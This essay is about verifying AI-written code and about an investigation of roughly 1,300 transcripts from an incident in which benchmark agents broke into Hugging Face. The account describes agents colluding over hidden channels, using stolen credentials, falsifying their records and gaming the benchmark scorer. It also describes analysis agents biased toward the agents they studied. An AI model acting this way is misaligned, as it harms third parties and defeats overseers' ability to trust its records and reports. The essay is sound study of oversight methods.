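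One task asks for a function, LOG_WARNING, that handles every warning a program prints. For warnings of several lines, Claude Opus 4.8 used the new function for the first line and printed the rest directly to the same place. Users would see the right text, so a test of the output would pass. But if someone later changed where LOG_WARNING sends its text, only the first line would go to the new place, a problem the maintainer had made a blocker.

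To find gaps in the criteria, each task's author tries to pass with a deliberately bad solution, then writes a valid but unusual one to see whether the grader wrongly rejects it. Maintainers spend over 40 hours on each task, so few companies could prepare every change this way.

In October 2026, Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* introduced larger tasks, whose reference solutions change 89% more lines on average than those in version 1.1. It also put more emphasis on thoroughness. If the instructions describe a bug in one place, the agent should also fix the same bug in similar places. Claude Opus 5.5 led at launch with 45.5%, down from 54.6% on version 1.1. In November, Anthropic reported 49.1% for Claude Fable 5.2.

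That figure is an average score, and the share of solutions that passed every blocker must be at least as high. If passing solutions earned 90% of the available points on average, about 55% of solutions passed. Scores on the two versions are also hard to compare because tasks in 2.0 have 43% more blockers. A model that passes each blocker 97% of the time, independently of the others, would pass all 20 blockers in 54% of attempts but all 29 in only 41%.

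### Reviewers who can't keep up

Most companies rely on developers to check what their tests can't. A developer submits a change as a pull request, and a colleague reviews it before it becomes part of the program. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers at a company that had set out to double its output with AI. Monthly pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, when the company attributed about 90% of them to AI. The share of pull requests that reverted, or undid, earlier work did not rise.

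The company merged the extra code partly by having people review less of it:

| Share of pull requests with | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| An automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

The total number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold, so for every 100 in early 2025 there were 310 a year later. On that scale, the number without any human review rose from roughly 11 to 99, while the number that people commented on rose from about 39 to 65.

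The steady revert rate is reassuring about sudden, obvious damage, but it says little about how well anyone reviewed the code. In simplified form,

share reverted = d × (1 − c) × r,

where d is the share of changes with a defect, c is the share of those that review catches, and r is the share of the remaining ones that people notice and undo. If d is 10%, c is 60% and r is 50%, people will revert 2% of changes. If AI halves the defects to 5% while review gets much worse and catches only 20%, the result is still 2%. The rate would also stay low if developers repaired defects with new changes instead of undoing the old ones, or didn't notice them for years.

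He and colleagues also checked whether AI-written changes were followed by extra bug fixes. In the two weeks after merging one, developers were no more likely to submit a bug fix in the same repository than a new feature. But the data did not show whether a fix involved the same files, and neither measure covers outages or code that is hard to maintain. The researchers concluded that there was no sign of a sudden drop in quality, but they did not rule out slower damage.

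Human review has also declined elsewhere. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined public code from 224 organizations, most of them AI developers. People reviewed about 80% of the pull requests without detectable AI use, and the rate was typically about eight percentage points lower for those with it. By June 2026, human comments per thousand lines of code had fallen to 36% of their early 2024 level for AI-assisted changes and 46% for the others, some of which may contain undetected AI-written code. Reviewers may comment less because automated tools now handle routine corrections, so fewer comments don't necessarily mean that people catch fewer serious problems.

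### Proofs that a machine can check

Formal verification can give a much stronger guarantee than tests or reviewers. Someone states a property of a program in a precise logical language, and a person or model writes a proof that the program has it. Software such as Lean or Rocq then checks every step against a fixed set of rules. The core of the checker is a small program, and it rejects invalid steps however long the search for the proof took.

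Fermat's Last Theorem is an extreme example of a short claim with a long proof. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026), Claude spent 11 days writing the first complete computer-checked proof, and newer models later did it in 30 hours. The 11-day proof has 13 million lines of Lean and about 29,500 intermediate theorems, but a person has to read only the final statement and the definitions it depends on to know what the proof establishes. Anthropic compared that statement with the one in Mathlib, Lean's community library, and ran the proof through a second, independent checker. Anthropic acknowledged that Mathlib would not yet accept the proof in its current form, so even work that is certainly correct can fail a maintainer's review.

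In October 2026, Anthropic and the verification company Theorem applied the method to ordinary software, as described in Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale*. They chose 123 libraries from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that tests open-source programs by fuzzing, or running them on huge numbers of generated inputs to look for crashes. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the proofs cover 239 of these test programs. They show that each program exits normally on every input under 64 MB, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check.

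Fuzzing could not establish this, because there are about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible inputs of just 16 bytes, and trying them all at a billion tests a second would take about 10²² years. The Russian technology site OpenNET reported in *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) that the work also uncovered hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, for which Claude prepared fixes. The proofs total about 180 million lines, far more than people could review, but the checker can process them all.

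### Proving the right property

A proof is only as useful as the property it establishes. A program that ignores its input and immediately exits would never crash, so it would satisfy the property in the OSS-Fuzz work but be useless. If the billing company gets a proof that every invoice equals the sum of its items plus tax, the program could still send each invoice to the wrong customer. A model can write both the property and the proof, but the checker can't detect a requirement missing from the property, so someone who knows what the program is for has to read the property and its definitions.

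Existing documents and code can supply some properties. In the same project, Claude proved that the Linux kernel's version of the compression software zlib follows RFC 1950, the published standard for the format. Theorem's *lf-lean* describes a tool that derives the property from existing source code when a model translates that code into another language. Models produced verified translations of 97% of 1,276 statements from a textbook, without anyone writing the properties by hand. But a translation proved to match a faulty original has the same fault. Similarly, the new billing program's invoices could match the old program's and still contain an old tax error.

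Proofs also rest on assumptions about everything outside the program. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* reports that fuzzing a verified version of zlib exposed a buffer overflow, in which a program writes past the end of its allotted memory. The error was in the Lean runtime, the software that runs Lean programs, which the proof did not cover. Anthropic and Theorem relied on fewer of these assumptions by proving properties of the compiled instructions instead of the source code. They still relied on a model of a RISC-V processor and the Linux environment, so the guarantee could fail on a real machine that behaves differently from the model.

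### Actions that leave no mark on the code

During the compiler project, one agent accidentally stopped every running copy of the command shell, including the one running its own loop, which ended its work. No test of the compiler would have detected this mistake, because it didn't change the compiler. Carlini ran the agents in containers, isolated environments that limit such damage. On a company's live server, the same command could have interrupted other people's work.

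The billing company could also check for some side effects, for example by comparing the list of database tables before and after the job and recording all outside connections. A person or a monitor has to read the record of the run to find any others, and monitors often miss harmful actions in long coding sessions.

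## Investigating 1,300 transcripts with teams of AI agents

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing on a cybersecurity benchmark broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages. About 700 joined the attack, mainly to learn how the benchmark's scorer worked.

Checking the agents' finished work could not explain this, so someone had to work out from the records what the agents had done and why. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, describe their attempt. They spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits. By the last visit they had about 1,300 transcripts, often many millions of tokens long, and more than 70,000 messages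 and files that the agents had exchanged. They took no payment but used roughly $400,000 of free model credits from OpenAI.

OpenAI did not permit publication of some of the exact figures, but if the average transcript had three million tokens, like the billing job, the whole set would come to 3.9 billion. Three people reading 250 words a minute for ten hours a day could read about 3.6 million tokens in six days, little more than one transcript. A model with a million-token window could hold only 1/3,900 of the set at once. In *Humans can’t fight AI with AI*, Albergotti (2026) gave a lower estimate for the transcripts, about 10,000 typical novels. At 100,000 words each, three full-time readers would still need about eleven years to read them.

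### Twelve questions for every context window

The researchers gave most of the reading to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. A long run fills many context windows one after another, so its transcript divides naturally by window. In what the researchers call a classifier sweep, the model checked every window for one kind of behavior, such as taking part in the attack, and listed the most relevant entries, if any. For each entry, it explained what was happening, chose a subcategory if one applied, rated the entry's importance from 1 to 5, and gave a reason for the rating.

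After each sweep, an analysis agent read the highest-rated entries and random samples covering every subcategory. It also searched the transcripts for context, and sometimes had a sub-agent read a whole transcript and answer questions about it. It then wrote one or more reports on how common and important the behavior was, with the most noteworthy examples. The researchers read these reports and checked what they could against the original records.

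The evaluation is therefore split by question as well as by time. The sweep covers every window, so unlike an agentic judge, it can't skip the decisive one. But the analysis agents mostly read what the sweep selected, and people mostly read what the analysis agents wrote, so a detail can be lost between layers, as in Anthropic's monitoring.

The ratings strongly affect which entries the analysis agent reads. If each window held a million tokens and yielded three entries, a single sweep of 3.9 billion tokens would produce 11,700 entries. If the agent read the 300 highest-rated entries and a random 200 of the others, it would have less than a 2% chance of reading a crucial entry that the model had wrongly rated 2.

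Twelve sweeps of the whole set would take

1,300 × 3 million × 12 = 46.8 billion tokens.

OpenAI raised the researchers' limit from 40 million tokens a minute to 180 million on the second visit and 400 million on the third. The twelve sweeps would take almost 20 hours at the first limit and about two hours at the final one. The same procedure would be affordable for a single important run. For the three-million-token billing job, it would read 36 million tokens and cost $288 at Fable 5.2's input price, or about $37 with caching.

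People's time was much scarcer. The table shows some of the sweeps and what came of them.

| The sweep looked for agents that | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Took part in the attack | About 700 agents did |
| Communicated outside the main message board | It found several other channels |
| Tried to delete or change messages | Some tried, but the sweep found no success |
| Tried to warn people | It returned ten cases. Only three to six were real, and those agents considered a warning but gave none |
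| Worked on large joint projects | The researchers had no time to read much of the analysis |
| Formed teams and coordinated their work | The researchers had no time to read much of the analysis |

The researchers also left a third sweep, on evading security checks, largely unread on the last visit, although they used examples from an earlier version. Models can answer more questions than people have time to consider, so people do not necessarily learn more from adding questions.

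Another problem is that someone has to think of the questions. Sloan, in *Digital pantograph*, objects that a model only answers the questions it is asked about a set of documents, while a person who reads them also thinks of new ones. The inquiry partly supports this objection. When the researchers had an agent search the transcripts for anything interesting, many of its claims did not hold up, though it found real examples of conflict between agents.

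However, a sweep can turn up things outside its own question. The sweep on deleted messages revealed a communication channel that the sweep for such channels had missed. Overlapping questions gave the researchers a second chance to notice it, but required another reading of the whole set.

### Testing whether the records were complete

The researchers at first lacked most of the relevant transcripts, so even perfect analysis would have misled them. OpenAI had given them about 285, which it had chosen by searching for signs of the intrusion. To find out how much was missing, they used the message board as a second record. If the set was complete, it should include a transcript from the author of every message on the board.

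On the second visit, an analysis agent drew 100 random messages and tried to trace each to its author. Fifteen of them concerned the attack, and the agent could tell who wrote only three of those. OpenAI searched more carefully and traced six. It then repeated the test on about 300 messages that clearly concerned the attack. It traced 25% of them and estimated that the true share was slightly higher, so the researchers had been studying roughly 30% of the activity.

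OpenAI responded with a much broader set of 1,196 transcripts, some of which the researchers already had. This time it selected them with a simple text search for agents that had used the main board. The researchers drew another 100 messages from the board and had an agent look for the exact point at which each author wrote its message:

| Result | Messages |
|---|---|
| Found the author and the exact action | 93 |
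| Found the author but not the exact action | 6 |
| Found neither | 1 |

The second row consists mostly of messages from periods missing from the transcripts, because a recording had ended early or the agent's working environment had been reset. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents in their set wrote well over 95% of the messages, and that the transcripts captured a bit over 90% of the activity on the board. With a sample of 100, the agents' share of the messages could be as low as about 95%, and the transcripts' coverage as low as 86%, at 95% confidence.

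This kind of test needs two records made in different ways. Some agent must have written each message on the board, even if that agent's transcript is missing. For the billing job, a company could pick random changes from the new database's own log and look in the trajectory for the command that made each one.

The test can't reveal activity missing from both records. An agent that communicated only through another channel would have left nothing on the main board, and the text search would not have selected its transcript. The researchers' scans suggested that other channels carried only a small minority of messages. The researchers' figures also apply only to July 7–13. OpenAI's technical report describes agents leaving each other messages as early as May and attacking its internal systems on July 19, both outside the period OpenAI had set for the inquiry.

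The additional transcripts changed the overall account as well as adding detail. Greenblatt, who did most of the transcript analysis, wrote in a thread on X that the three did not understand how the agents had organized their work until the third visit, and grasped much of it only on the final day. Cotra (2026) recounts in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* that they discovered on their second-to-last day that some agents had falsified parts of their own records. If the inquiry had ended after the two days originally planned, its report would have missed both the agents' organization and the falsified records.

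### Putting the events in order

The transcripts also lacked timestamps for individual actions. Because 1,200 agents were working at once, the researchers needed them to tell which agents had discovered something and which had copied it. OpenAI could supply only approximate start and end times for each run.

The researchers had an analysis agent write a program that looked for places where a tool had shown an agent the current time. The program then estimated the times in between by assuming that every entry took equally long. If the clock showed t₁ at entry k₁ and t₂ at entry k₂, the estimate for entry k is

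t = t₁ + (t₂ − t₁) × (k − k₁) / (k₂ − k₁).

Suppose the clock showed 14:00 at entry 100 and 14:30 at entry 160. The program would place entry 120 at 14:10. But if a slow command had delayed entry 101 by 25 minutes, and the remaining entries had been evenly spaced over the other five minutes, entry 120 would have occurred at about 14:27.

To measure such errors, the researchers removed a known time, estimated it from the known times around it, and compared the two. Over about 139,000 cases, the median error was 12 seconds, and 99.8% of the estimates were within five minutes. The worst was about nine hours off. The test somewhat understates the errors, because known times tend to occur in clusters and the test required one on each side. Estimates are less reliable near the start or end of a transcript and where clock readings are rare.

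OpenAI therefore looked up the true times of 20 actions. The program's times were within seconds for the ten actions where it had read a clock, and within a few minutes for the ten where it had estimated. That is accurate enough to follow an attack that developed over several days, but not always enough to tell which of two agents acted first.

### What the analysis agents got wrong

The researchers could check times against a clock, but they had no such standard for most of what the analysis agents told them, and they noticed some mistakes only after a long delay. One agent overlooked a large amount of data while preparing an early figure. Another made up several differences between two sets of transcripts.

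The sweeps also missed cases they were meant to catch. An early sweep for deception did not find the falsified records. After follow-up work uncovered some, the researchers added a sweep for tampering, which led them to 96 affected transcripts, about 7% of the set. Even this sweep missed some cases they already knew about. They report no test in which they planted known examples and counted how many a sweep found, as Anthropic did with its five acted-out attacks, so the sweeps' recall is unknown.

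The figures also depend on how strictly the model interprets a question. According to one sweep, at least 20% of the agents were clearly interested in tampering with their records. Earlier estimates used looser criteria that included some related behavior, and came to around 50%. Neither figure is simply wrong, but they give very different impressions of the agents.

Counting messages was also difficult. Single messages were often unintelligible, so the researchers had a model pick out the most important ones in each context window and describe them in context. The resulting database contained about 110,000 seemingly distinct messages, but the researchers had counted only a little over 70,000 messages and files on the board. They think the model listed some messages twice and included many that agents had tried but failed to post. They could tell the database was inflated by comparing it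 with the board, so they used it only as a guide to the mix of activities.

A subtler error was that GPT-5.6 Sol often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was studying. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change to a private Hugging Face project, under a harmless-sounding description. The analysis agent's account did not make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. A second analysis agent, reviewing the case, suggested that the first might have exaggerated the concern because the attacker had approval "from the board". This meant the other agents on the message board, whose approval Albergotti compared to that of a bank robber's fellow robbers.

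The second agent ran the same model and showed the same bias. The researchers suspected that the bias affected their overall impression of the incident, because the analysis agents also chose most of the examples the researchers read. The agents in the transcripts may therefore look better-intentioned, or more impressive and better coordinated, than they were.

The analysis agents' reports were hard to use. They ran to well over a thousand pages and often failed to highlight the most important findings. At 400 tokens a page, a thousand pages are about one ten-thousandth of the original 3.9 billion tokens, but one person would still need 20 hours to read them. Greenblatt and the others asked the agents to present their arguments and evidence clearly enough for a person to check, but this often didn't work because a quoted message made little sense without the events that led up to it.

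Wijk and colleagues believe that a reasonable human researcher with similar instructions and enough time would have avoided most of these errors and written more useful reports. Better prompts helped only somewhat. They are less confident in their account than they would be for a simpler incident that people could investigate by hand. But they say a similar investigation would have been completely infeasible without AI in the time they had, and that the agents helped them understand the incident much faster.

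Both halves of this judgment seem right, but they don't apply equally to every finding. The finding that hundreds of agents joined the attack is fairly secure, because the evidence appears in hundreds of transcripts and on the board, and a modest number of errors would hardly change it. Findings that something rarely or never happened are much weaker. The sweeps turned up only a few faint signs that agents wanted to hide from people rather than from automatic checks, and the researchers warn that stronger examples could exist. OpenAI also reported little evidence of attempts to thwart human reviewers, after reviewing millions of training and evaluation runs. No human team could have read so many runs, so a weakness in automated review could have affected both results.

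### An analyst with a conflict of interest

GPT-5.6 Sol was also an awkward choice of analyst because about 5% of the agents in the attack ran on the same model. The rest ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had since made inaccessible, so the researchers could not query it or rerun its tasks.

Wijk and colleagues found no case of an analysis agent lying to them, but they were not confident they would have noticed. An honest analyst that sympathizes with the agents it studies and a dishonest one that protects them could write very similar reports. The model had already worked with other agents on activities it knew to be unwanted. They also worried that reading many examples of agents helping each other cheat might make the model more likely to do the same.

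A dishonest analyst could mislead people mainly by leaving things out, and checking its examples would not reveal this. To look for omissions, people could read transcripts picked at random. They would need to read 29 in full to have a 95% chance of seeing a behavior that occurs in a tenth of the 1,300 transcripts. With three million tokens per transcript and a reading speed of 250 words a minute, this would take one person 4,350 hours, or more than two years of full-time work. Random excerpts would be quicker to read, but a person could easily fail to recognize the behavior without its context.

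Rerunning the sweeps with another developer's model would take far less of people's time, and that model might be less biased toward the agents in the transcripts. A person could read any window the two models disagreed about. The researchers describe using only OpenAI's models. The simple text searches, the direct count of messages on the board and the 20 true times from OpenAI depended least on a model's honesty.

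Greenblatt thinks such investigations will get harder because AI agents' ability to pursue large, unwanted projects is growing faster than the help that better models give investigators. In this case, the analysis agents were about as capable as the agents they studied, but the incident was still not easy to understand. This judgment is based on one incident, and three people working for six days could not try many alternatives. They were still improving their methods on the last visit, when they had the most complete data and the highest token limit.

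This inquiry was also easier than later ones may be. The agents reasoned and communicated in words that people could read, though with difficulty, and most of them were trying to fool an automatic scorer rather than a human investigator. Greenblatt expects future incidents to involve more activity, more capable agents and perhaps reasoning that never appears as text. A sweep could still examine every window of such a run, but if the transcript didn't include the reasoning, investigators would have to infer the agents' motives from their actions alone.
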